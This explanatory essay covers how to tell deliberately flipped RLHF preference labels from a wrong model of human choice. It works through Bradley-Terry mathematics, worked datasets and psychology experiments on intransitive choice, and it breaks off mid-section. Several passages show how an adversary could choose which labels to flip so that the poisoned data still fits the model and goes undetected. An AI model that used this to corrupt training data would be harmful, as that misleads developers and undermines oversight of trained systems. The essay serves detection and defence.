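# How to tell deliberately corrupted preference labels from a wrong model of human choice

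## Preference labels, choice models and two ways of being misled

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good result, such as a helpful answer or a well-told story. Usually a person, called an annotator, compares two outputs and picks the better one. The record of that pick is called a preference label.

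To train a system on preference labels, developers interpret them using a choice model, an assumed rule that links what people value to the probability of each choice they make. This can mislead developers if people choose by a different rule or if someone has falsified the labels. In either case, the labels can fail to match the model, and the system can learn to pursue something people never wanted.

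The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the most common choice model in 1952. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the training method to two groups that in 2011 independently proposed learning from comparisons of behaviour instead of numerical rewards.

### From a comparison to a trained system

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe one large collection of preference labels in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They took prompts from real users' conversations and had two different language models answer each one. Three to five annotators then graded each pair of answers on a six-step scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, and gave a short written reason. Over 6,400 people in 77 countries took part. The team kept only the three annotations per pair that agreed most, and dropped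 the pair if even those three lay far apart. This left 40,476 pairs.

This step matters to anyone who later looks for falsified labels in such a dataset, because it removes many of the labels that stood out. It probably also inflates the agreement figures. For HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.878 over 9,125 pairs, while *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.389 over about 12,000. Other design choices also affect the labels. Few human preference datasets let annotators say they are indifferent, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), so an arbitrary choice is recorded as a preference.

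The Bradley-Terry model gives each output a score, its reward, and makes the chance of preferring one output a function of the difference between two scores:

P(A over B) = sigma(r_A − r_B), where sigma(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the gap is 1 and sigma(1) is about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that annotators will pick A about 73 times in 100 and B, the worse output, the other 27. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same prediction because only the gap matters.

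In standard RLHF, developers use this formula to train a reward model, a network that assigns a reward to any output. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that get high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. It uses a known result about the best possible trade-off between reward and drift. At that optimum, an output's reward equals the strength of the drift penalty times the logarithm of a ratio (the trained model's probability of the output over the starting model's), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so this term cancels when one reward is subtracted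 from the other. Developers can therefore train on the labels directly by putting the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula, which DPO keeps as its model of human choice.

In both methods, a label has more influence the more it contradicts the current scores. For a pair with a reward gap of 3, a label favouring the better output has weight sigma(−3), about 0.05, in the update, while a label favouring the worse one has weight sigma(3), about 0.95. One reversed label on an easy pair like this therefore moves the scores about twenty times as much as one correct label.

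### The Boltzmann rule

Researchers who infer rewards from other kinds of behaviour, such as a person's demonstration of a task, need a formula for more than two options. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to bring comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and even switching a robot off under a single scheme:

P(option) = exp(beta × reward of the option) / sum of exp(beta × reward) over all options

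Beta is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably people choose the better option. (DPO uses the same letter for an unrelated quantity, the strength of its drift penalty.) For three options with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials at beta = 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so people choose the options 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. At beta = 2, they choose the best option 87% of the time. At beta = 0, they choose each option a third of the time, whatever its reward.

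With only two options, the rule reduces to sigma(beta × gap), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap scaled by beta. Doubling beta and halving every reward leaves every probability unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot distinguish a careful annotator who sees small differences in reward from a careless one who sees large differences.

### What the formulas assume

Developers who fit either formula accept several claims about people at once, and honest people are known to break most of them.

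The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a single score. Ten outputs make 45 pairs, each of which could have its own choice probability, but the model has to produce all 45 probabilities from nine free numbers, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026). In the model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is the difference between their scores, so for any three outputs the differences from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A must sum to zero. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly when this holds for every three outputs. For example, if annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model requires them to choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 75% of the time, their choices still consistently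 rank A above B and B above C, but no set of scores fits them.

The same scores imply transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two win rates. An intransitive set of choices (A over B, B over C, C over A) can therefore arise only by chance.

The formulas also imply independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available. In the three-option example at beta = 1, the odds of A against B are about 2.7 to 1, and removing the third option does not change them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) connects this property to an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, of which the Boltzmann rule is an instance.

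Standard practice assumes that all annotators belong to one population. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as imperfect readings of a common truth.

Finally, under Bradley-Terry, people err less often as the reward gap grows. They choose the worse output 38% of the time at a gap of 0.5, 27% at 1 and 5% at 3. The model does not fit someone who errs equally often on easy and hard pairs.

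### Misspecification and corruption

Misspecification means that the true choice behaviour lies outside the family of behaviours the choice model allows. It can occur even when everyone answers honestly. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that are mistaken about which options a person had to choose from. In the most extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice to be the worst option available and learns roughly the opposite of what the person wants, so honest answers interpreted wrongly can do as much damage as deliberately false ones.

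The fitting procedure returns scores whether or not the model is right, and it does not flag a wrong model. Halpern and colleagues show that in an idealised case, with unlimited labels and a separate, unconstrained score for each output, the fitted rewards rank outputs by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. This is the Borda count, an old voting rule, and the result holds even when the choices do not follow Bradley-Terry.

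The word "misspecified" has a second use in this literature. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, apply it to a language model too limited to express the true reward. The failures they describe occur even with unlimited labels drawn from a true Bradley-Terry model, so they come from the trained system and are not evidence about how people choose. A more flexible network can fix that problem, but Wills and colleagues show that it cannot correct for preferences that violate the triangle condition.

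A preference label is corrupted when someone deliberately records a different label from the one an honest annotator would have given. The simplest form of corruption is the label flip, which records the rejected output as the preferred one. Annotators can corrupt labels, and so can anyone else with access to the stored file. If a tired annotator clicks the wrong button, the error doesn't count as corruption because it wasn't deliberate.

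What counts as an honest label depends on what the annotator was asked to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators may have: extending the designers' own judgment to new cases, supplying evidence about some fact, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. Suppose an annotator likes output A but believes the designers would choose B. The honest label is B if the annotator's role is to extend the designers' judgment, but A if it is to represent the public. An investigator therefore can't say what a false label would be without knowing the instructions that annotators received.

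### Random error, disagreement and strategy

Three other things produce surprising labels, and people often mistake them for corruption or for a wrong model.

Honest random error is the scatter that the formulas already contain. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better", as the formulas predict. If each answer were an independent draw with the same odds on every pair, 68% agreement would correspond to a person who picks the favoured side 80% of the time. It is therefore ordinary for people to reverse their own labels a few days later. Some of this scatter may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that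 people answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and that models of random choice do not distinguish these answers from weak preferences.

Annotators can also differ from one another, which is called heterogeneity. Two annotators can each answer consistently and still disagree, because they want different things or understand the task differently. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The sign of heterogeneity is disagreement that remains when each annotator answers the same question again. A 50–50 split in a single round of labels could come from indifferent annotators or from two groups that firmly disagree.

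When annotators have different preferences, fitting one set of scores to all of them makes the choice model misspecified. For example, suppose a third of annotators rank three outputs A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines strategic misreporting as deliberately labelling according to a false reward to pull the trained system towards the annotator's true reward. In the paper's example, an annotator who disagrees with everyone else gains influence by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including the annotator, cares about. Under this definition, the false labels still follow the Bradley-Terry formula,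 but with the wrong scores, so that annotator's own labels need not show any misfit.

It is more useful to treat strategic labels separately from corruption, although they could strictly count as corruption because they are false on purpose. Unlike a saboteur who wants the system to fail, a strategic annotator has a real preference that the developer may well owe some weight. A different rule for combining labels can also reduce the annotator's motive to exaggerate, and Kleine Buening and colleagues propose one based on medians.

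### Why "noise" is a poor word for all this

Technical papers tend to call all of these noise. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) motivate their work with personal bias, ambiguity, lack of training and malicious annotators, and treat them all as sources of corrupted labels. They test their method on simulated annotators. Their "stochastic noise model" draws each label with probability sigma(gap / tau). This is the Boltzmann rule with beta equal to 1/tau, so the errors are honest, random and entirely within the choice model. Their "myopic noise model" simulates a person who gives more weight to the later moments of a robot's behaviour. That person is honest and systematic but does not fit the Boltzmann rule, so this is a case of misspecification. Elsewhere, "noise" refers to heterogeneity, as when developers take a majority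 vote on each pair and discard the minority's labels as noise.

Using a single word for these problems is harmful because no single remedy works for all of them. Collecting more labels per pair averages out random error, but it doesn't correct a wrong choice model. If an adversary controls a fixed share of the annotators, it also adds more false labels along with the true ones.

Suppose a developer finds that annotators chose the worse output on 14% of the pairs with a reward gap of 3, where the Bradley-Terry model predicts 5%. An adversary could have produced that figure by reversing a random tenth of the labels, but so could honest annotators who clicked without reading on a fifth of the pairs. The developer needs other evidence to tell whether someone corrupted the labels or the model of human choice is wrong.

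## Why the labels alone cannot settle the question

The adversary in that example reversed labels at random, so some of the reversals corrected labels that had favoured the worse output. An adversary who reads the labels first can reverse only those that favour the better output, and then needs to reverse 9% of all labels instead of 10% to raise the error rate from 5% to 14%. With enough reversals, the same adversary could make a Bradley-Terry population look like any other population, and the number needed is easy to calculate.

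### The smallest number of flips

Suppose the choice model gives annotators a probability p of choosing A over B, and the share recorded in the data is q. Each flip changes one label, so getting from p to q takes flips on at least |p − q| of the pair's labels. That share is also enough. If q is the lower number, the adversary reverses labels that favour A, and there are always enough of them because p − q cannot exceed p. Over a whole dataset, the smallest share of flipped labels is

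sum over pairs of (the pair's share of all labels) × |p − q|

Statisticians call this quantity the total variation distance between the predicted and the recorded labels. It compares long-run rates, but in a finite dataset the rate among honest labels varies around p by chance. With 1,000 labels and p = 0.73, the standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points, so chance alone can explain a gap of one point.

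An investigator who suspects corruption usually assumes a corruption budget, the largest share of labels that an adversary could control. If honest people's choices lie within that budget of some Bradley-Terry model, the investigator can always explain them as that model's choices plus corruption. A budget of 50% can explain every possible dataset this way, because a model with equal rewards predicts 50% for every pair and no recorded share is more than 50 points from that. Corrupted labels can also always be explained as honest choices, however an adversary changed them, because a population of honest people could have chosen at exactly the recorded rate for each pair.

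An adversary who controls a small share of the labels can still reverse every label on a few pairs. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs with the same number of labels each, controlling 1% of the labels is enough to do this to ten pairs.

Researchers in robust statistics have long used the equivalence between a wrong model and corrupted data. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, lists model misspecification among the innocent causes of contaminated data and data poisoning among the malicious ones. A single mathematical model covers both, in which an adversary inspects the sample and replaces a fixed share of it. Hopkins and Li (2024), in *Adversarially-Robust Inference on Trees via Belief Propagation*, explain why. If the true distribution is close to one that the model allows, an adversary could have altered samples from the allowed distribution until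 they looked like samples from the true one, so an algorithm that withstands the adversary also withstands the misspecification. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, applies this idea to preference labels in a proof about misspecified preference learning, writing each choice probability as mostly Bradley-Terry plus a small remainder that an adversary may set at will.

The algorithm works whichever threat is present, so it suits someone who only wants an estimate that is never far off, but it doesn't help identify the threat. More data of the same kind doesn't help either. In the simplest case that Kamath treats, a statistician estimates the centre of a bell curve by taking the median of n samples, and the error is of the order of 1/√n plus the share of altered samples. Collecting more samples shrinks the first term but not the second, which no other estimator can remove.

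The right learning target also depends on which explanation is true. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) compares an adversary who can alter only labels with "agnostic noise", the usual setting in learning theory for labels that no function available to the learner explains. The two are equally hard up to polynomial factors in data and computing time. But a learner under agnostic noise can be scored against either the original function or the corrupted one, and a developer with preference labels faces the same choice. If an adversary falsified labels, the developer wants to recover what annotators would have said, but if the choice model is wrong, the labels already record what annotators said and the developer needs a better way to interpret them.

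### Two small datasets

Suppose three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and each pair has the same number of labels. The table compares the Bradley-Terry model's predictions from those rewards with two datasets that an investigator might find.

| | Predicted from rewards 2, 1, 0 | Misfitting dataset | Well-fitting dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 73% | 82% |
| B over C | 73% | 73% | 62% |
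| A over C | 88% | 62% | 88% |
| Smallest share of all labels flipped | none | 8.6% | 6.5% |

In the misfitting dataset, annotators choose A over C far less often than their other choices imply. Flips on 26% of the A–C labels, or 8.6% of all labels, would explain this. Any other set of Bradley-Terry scores would require more flips. But honest annotators could equally have produced the dataset if they compare A and C differently from the other pairs. Perhaps A and B differ noticeably only in accuracy, as do B and C, while A is also much longer than C and some annotators dislike length. Those annotators would then prefer A to C less strongly than their choices on the other two pairs imply.

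How much of the data an adversary must control depends on their access to it. An adversary who can read the A–C labels and choose which to reverse must reverse 26% of them. One who instead places annotators who always vote for C needs them to supply 29% of the A–C labels, because some of the honest labels they replace would have favoured C anyway. This second case matches an older contamination model from the statistician Peter Huber, in which the adversary contributes data without seeing the rest. An adversary who reverses labels blindly must reverse 34%. In all three cases, 62% of the A–C labels in the file favour A.

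The well-fitting dataset is more troubling because nothing in it looks wrong. An adversary who wanted to make B look worse reversed about 87 of every 1,000 A–B labels and 109 of every 1,000 B–C labels, and left the A–C labels alone. The resulting labels are exactly what the Bradley-Terry model predicts when the rewards are 2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so the dataset will pass any fit test, however many labels it contains. An investigator who had only these labels would conclude that people honestly rate B that low.

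If the adversary could flip more labels, it could bring B level with C by flipping 12.7% of all labels, and the fit would still be perfect. Flipping 56% would turn rewards of 2, 1 and 0 into 0, 1 and 2. How well the model fits therefore cannot prove that the labels are corrupt or that they are honest. Corruption produces a misfit only when the adversary is careless, doesn't know the other labels or can't reach all the pairs it would need to adjust.

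### Random flips and a lower beta

Unplanned flips by an adversary change the data detectably, but the change resembles the effect of ordinary carelessness. If honest annotators would choose the better answer in a pair with probability p, and an adversary reverses a random 10% of labels, the recorded rate becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. For a reward gap of 1, the rate falls from 73% to 68%. In log-odds, which equal the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.78 and a gap of 3 shrinks to 1.83.

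For small gaps this looks very much like a rationality parameter (beta) of 0.8, which multiplies every gap by 0.8:

| Reward gap | Honest, beta = 1 | Beta = 1 with 10% random flips | Honest, beta = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 59.8% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 86.2% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 89.5% | 98.2% |

The difference is clear only on easy pairs, where the gap is large. With random flips, the recorded rate cannot rise above 90%, whereas with a lower beta it still approaches 100% as the gap grows. At a gap of 1, an investigator would need about 33,000 labels for the difference between the last two columns to reach two standard errors, compared with about 160 at a gap of 3. Both figures assume that the investigator knows the true gaps, which in practice must be estimated from the same labels.

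Labels on a single pair cannot distinguish corruption from a wrong model of choice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a pair that simulated annotators label correctly 90% of the time. Doubling the temperature (the inverse of beta) lowers this to 75%. Randomly flipping 19% of the labels would have the same effect, as would flipping a carefully chosen 15%. Estimating beta separately does not help either. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) does this by requiring a set of reward weights to add up to one, but this fixes the scale of the rewards by convention, so a low beta computed this way is not independent evidence that annotators were careless.

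Suppose the investigator has many easy pairs and finds that the recorded rate levels off at 90%. This rules out a lower beta as the whole explanation, but it does not rule out honest inattention. If annotators click without reading on a fifth of the pairs, the recorded rate is 0.1 + 0.8p, the same as with 10% random flips. The rates match at every gap, so collecting more labels cannot distinguish the two explanations.

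Researchers use this formula under both names. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumes a 10% chance that the person responds at random, because people keep making mistakes even when the difference between two clips is extreme. This is equivalent to flipping 5% of labels at random. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) adds the same term but estimates its size from data, and notes that the 2017 paper did not explain its 10% figure. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated human teachers, has separate settings for beta and the probability of a flipped label, and treats both as features of realistic people.

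*Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (Suh, Tan and Zhao, 2016), by contrast, attributes the flips to an adversarial group whose preferences are the reverse of everyone else's. It also considers adversaries who answer at random, as Christiano and colleagues' inattentive person does. An investigator who knows the size of the adversarial group can recover the honest rates by subtracting the adversaries' share from the observed rate, then dividing by the difference between the two groups' shares. With 10% adversaries, this turns 0.1 + 0.8p back into p. The correction works equally well if inattention caused the errors. It requires more labels as the groups approach equal size, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference in shares. With 40% adversaries, the investigator needs 25 times as many labels as with none.

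Psychologists who study perception have the same difficulty with lapses, which are wrong answers unrelated to the stimulus. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* notes that lapses are easiest to identify from errors on easy trials, and that a model without them can give a wrong estimate of a person's sensitivity. *Psychophysical measurements in children* states that nobody can tell from the data alone that a particular answer came from inattention. Only the overall lapse rate is detectable, because it lowers the maximum score on easy trials by half that rate. If a child lapses on 5% of trials, performance levels off at 97.5%.

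Even the ceiling on accuracy can be misleading. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* points out that people may make errors on the easiest items in an experiment because their sensitivity is poor, because their way of weighing evidence shifts over time, or because the range of items was too narrow to include any really easy ones. The range is likely to be too narrow in preference data, where both answers often come from similar language models and few pairs differ greatly in quality.

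Falsification in a consistent direction can stand out better than random flips in the raw file, but ordinary training discards that evidence. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, consider errors that favour whichever output stands in a given position. Swapping the two outputs of a pair also swaps the label, and a reward model treats both versions as the same comparison. In their example, the first output should win 80% of the time, and errors reverse half of the remaining labels so that they favour the first output too. The training objective is then the same as if each label had a 10% chance of being flipped, so a developer who inspects only the fitted reward model cannot recover the direction of the errors.

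### Opposite rewards, same choices

Behaviour alone also cannot settle the question in the most extreme case, where every label means the opposite of what it seems to mean. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. A choice model is a planner for the special case of comparisons.

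"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the behaviour observed. It then defines a reversed planner, which does with any reward what the original planner would have done with its negative. Giving the reversed planner the negative of the original reward therefore produces exactly the same behaviour.

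In the Bradley-Terry model, for example, if answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and beta is 1, annotators choose A over B 73% of the time. Rewards of −2, −1 and 0 with a beta of −1 give the same percentage, and every other pair matches too. The same labels could therefore come from annotators who want good answers and usually pick them, from annotators who want bad answers but usually fail to pick them, or from annotators who want bad answers and usually pick them, if someone later reverses every label.

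More observation cannot help, because the observer in this setting already knows what the person would do in every situation. The ambiguity can also do harm. Whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, under some compatible reward it loses at least half as much as the worst possible course of action could lose. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. They regard a biased person's behaviour as a corrupted version of ideal behaviour, so for them too, misspecification and corruption are mathematically the same problem.

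Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the far-fetched one that people secretly want the worst answer. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the pair takes only a short extra instruction to negate both parts, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that the person is perfectly rational and the reward is to do whatever the person does. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour, and this one is barely longer. A sensible explanation has to add a good deal, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers sway people when they price wine as opposed to chocolate. Armstrong said in a short talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to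 be ones like "humans are fully rational".

The equivalence of the reversed pair is proved without any assumption about people, but the claim that sensible explanations are much more complicated is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. Program length also depends on the programming language, and they acknowledge that their result is false in some contrived languages. Even in a reasonable language, two explanations that are "about equally simple" can differ in length by a few symbols. If one is ten binary digits shorter, a strict simplicity rule favours it by about 1,000 to 1, and the theorem does not guarantee that the sensible explanation would be the shorter one.

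Hardly anyone will suspect that every label in an ordinary preference dataset is reversed, but simplicity doesn't settle the realistic cases either. In the misfitting dataset, the corrupt and honest explanations each add one number to the Bradley-Terry model. The corrupt explanation adds the share of A–C labels flipped, and the honest one adds the true log-odds of A against C.

### The full range of explanations for one pair

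Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out exactly how much a set of anonymous labels leaves undetermined in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. They assume that each annotator has a stable type, which may reflect values, habits or a way of understanding the task. An annotator of a given type who compares two answers prefers the first, prefers the second or has no preference, each with some probability. The interface requires a choice, so annotators with no preference pick either answer with equal probability.

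Three numbers describe the annotators' responses to a pair:

- mu, the average preference, from −1 (everyone favours B) to 1 (everyone favours A);
- tau, the persistent disagreement, which is the variance between types in how far they lean towards A;
- alpha, the share of responses in which the annotator has no preference.

The chance that a label favours A is (1 + mu)/2. Tau and alpha do not appear in this formula, so only mu can be inferred from the labels. By the theorem, the possible values of alpha are exactly those from 0 to 1 − |mu|, and for each alpha, those of tau are exactly those from 0 to 1 − alpha − mu². For every such combination, some population would produce the same labels.

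For the A–B pair at 73%, mu is 0.46. All annotators might be alike, each choosing A 73% of the time, so tau and alpha are both zero. Or 73% of them might always choose A and the other 27% always choose B, which gives a tau of 0.79. Or 46% might always choose A while the other 54% have no preference and split evenly, which gives an alpha of 0.54. A developer should respond differently to each case. Averaging out inconsistency makes sense if the annotators are all alike, but in the second case it would ignore the preference of the 27% who always choose B.

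If two populations produce the same distribution of labels, any procedure that uses only those labels to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of the two. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues tested a decision rule that used 512 anonymous labels per question to choose between averaging, personalising and asking again. It did little better than chance. They propose asking the same annotator twice and letting annotators abstain, both of which require new data.

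In this model, all the annotators answer sincerely, and the coin toss is the only distortion. But the corollary's proof uses only the fact that two explanations predict the same labels, so the corollary also applies to an honest population and a corrupted one whenever their labels have the same distribution, as in both small datasets above.

Adding an adversary can only widen the range of explanations. In this mathematics, someone paid to choose B every time is another stable type, so the 27% who always choose B might be sincere or might be saboteurs. Mu also becomes uncertain. If an adversary may have flipped up to 10% of a pair's labels and the file shows 62% for A, the honest rate could be anywhere from 52% to 72%. If the file showed 58%, the honest rate could be as low as 48%, so the investigator could not be sure which answer most people prefer.

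However, the theorem treats each pair separately, and labels are more informative under a choice model that links pairs. With enough labels, an investigator can establish that the three rates in the misfitting dataset cannot all come from honest Bradley-Terry annotators. This still leaves open whether honest annotators follow another rule or an adversary altered the labels of Bradley-Terry annotators.

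### Assumptions that break the tie

An investigator needs evidence from outside the labels to choose between these explanations. The easiest evidence to add is a limit on how many labels an adversary could have altered. Suppose the investigator learns from access logs that outsiders could have altered at most 5% of the labels. Flips alone would have to affect 8.6% of the labels to account for the misfitting dataset, so honest annotators must depart from the Bradley-Terry model to some extent. Such a limit can rule out corruption as the full explanation, but it can never show that corruption took place.

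To show that labels were deliberately corrupted, an investigator must assume some limit on how honest people choose. *CURATRON* (2024) assumes that honest preferences across many answers follow a simple underlying pattern, and that an adversary has altered only a small share of the pairs. Under those conditions, its algorithm can separate the pattern from the exceptions, and every pair it flags is one the adversary altered. But if honest people judge a few pairs in a way that breaks the pattern, perhaps because those answers touch on a sensitive subject, the algorithm cannot distinguish these pairs from corrupted ones.

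Other assumptions concern how the adversary operates. Suh and colleagues rule out the mirror-image explanation by assuming that faithful annotators outnumber adversarial ones. Nishimori and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the labels in either direction are wrong and that the error rates do not vary from pair to pair. Under these assumptions, their training method preserves the true ranking of answers. An adversary who concentrates on a few pairs violates the second assumption.

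An adversary can do far more damage by choosing which data to corrupt than by corrupting data selected at random. Hopkins and Li study a signal that passes down a branching tree, with occasional copying errors at each step, and ask whether an observer who sees only the ends of the branches can work out the original signal. An adversary who chooses which ends to alter can make this impossible by altering a share that shrinks towards zero as the tree deepens. If the ends the adversary may alter are selected at random, and the signal is strong enough, the observer can succeed even when the adversary can alter a fixed share of them. For preference labels, it therefore matters a great deal whether a suspected annotator could pick which comparisons to label or received them at random.

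Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions they need "normative" because these concern what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake, which cannot be learned from observing behaviour. An investigator needs a few of these, including the assumption that annotators do not generally want bad answers. Most of the investigator's other assumptions concern ordinary facts about who had access to the file, how the developer assigned the work and what people usually do when they compare such answers.

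Such facts change the probability of tampering even when the labels do not. Suppose an investigator initially puts the chance that someone tampered with the misfitting dataset at 1 in 20. If tampering and honest choice were equally likely to produce these labels, the chance stays at 1 in 20. The labels change it only if the investigator has grounds to expect different misfits from adversaries and honest people. For instance, someone who wanted to promote C would have had good reason to reverse B–C labels as well, yet those match the model exactly. Annotators who find A and C hard to compare would still label B–C pairs as the model predicts. This favours the honest explanation, but only to the extent that the investigator is right about the adversary's motives and about how honest people choose.

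## Intransitive choices by honest people

Psychologists have argued since the 1960s over whether honest people ever truly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. An investigator needs to know because, under the Bradley-Terry model, honest choices form such a cycle only by chance, and an adversary can create one by reversing the labels on a single pair.

Chance cycles are common. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, three labels (one per pair) form a cycle 13% of the time. Researchers therefore look at choice rates over many labels. Suppose people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out three standards for how often they must then choose A over C:

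- weak stochastic transitivity: at least half the time;
- moderate stochastic transitivity: at least as often as the lower of the other two rates;
- strong stochastic transitivity: at least as often as the higher of the other two rates.

The Bradley-Terry model implies the strong standard and also fixes the exact rate. In the misfitting dataset, people chose A over B and B over C 73% of the time, but A over C only 62% of the time. Those rates fail the strong and moderate standards but meet the weak one, so they don't form a cycle.

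### Tversky's gambles

Several experiments in the 1950s and early 1960s looked for cycles in people's choice rates and found none that chance could not explain. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce them on purpose, with five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
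| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card that showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so the difference in chance between neighbouring gambles was much harder to see than the difference in prize.

Suppose a person takes the bigger prize when two gambles' chances of winning differ by 2/24 or less, and the better chance when they differ by more. The chances for a and c differ by 2/24, so the person takes a for the extra 50 cents. The chances for c and e also differ by 2/24, so the person takes c over e. But the two ignored differences add up to 4/24 between a and e, so the person takes e over a, which completes the cycle. Tversky gives the example of a buyer who adds power steering, a radio and other extras to a $2,089 car because each costs little, ends up at $2,593,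 and then would rather have the basic car.

Not everyone follows such a rule, so Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates. The eight who mostly took the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles but preferred e to a came back for five weekly sessions. They chose between every pair 20 times in all, with unrelated gambles mixed in to stop them remembering earlier answers. Six of the eight had cyclic choice rates. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Another participant explained the rule in an interview almost exactly as above. Asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, this student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

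Tversky found the same pattern when students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Of 36 students, 15 passed the screening, and Tversky then spaced the applicants' scores to suit each student's apparent threshold. About 31% of the triples in their answers were intransitive. Tversky expected 20% from students who met the weak standard but answered with some randomness.

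The spacing of the gambles affects how often people choose intransitively. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the intransitive pattern on the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps between the gambles' chances of winning.

Ignoring small differences is an extreme case of a more general method that people may use to choose between two options. They compare the options attribute by attribute, judge the size of each difference, and weigh the advantages against the disadvantages. Tversky proved that when options have three or more attributes, this method is transitive only if the weight of each difference is proportional to its size. Answers from a language model differ in accuracy, length, tone and other attributes. An annotator who compares them this way would be intransitive over some possible set of answers if doubling a difference in accuracy more than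 doubled its weight.

### Cyclic preferences or changing ones?

Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight participants. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in the test and could reject transitivity for only one.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a person whose preferences are transitive at every moment can still have cyclic choice rates. In their example, a student repeatedly offers an adviser two of three meeting places, A, B and C, and the adviser always picks the nearer one. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days, so the places rank ABC from nearest to farthest on one day, BCA on another and CAB on the third. Over the term, the adviser picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

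Such a person's choice rates must still obey a limit, the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

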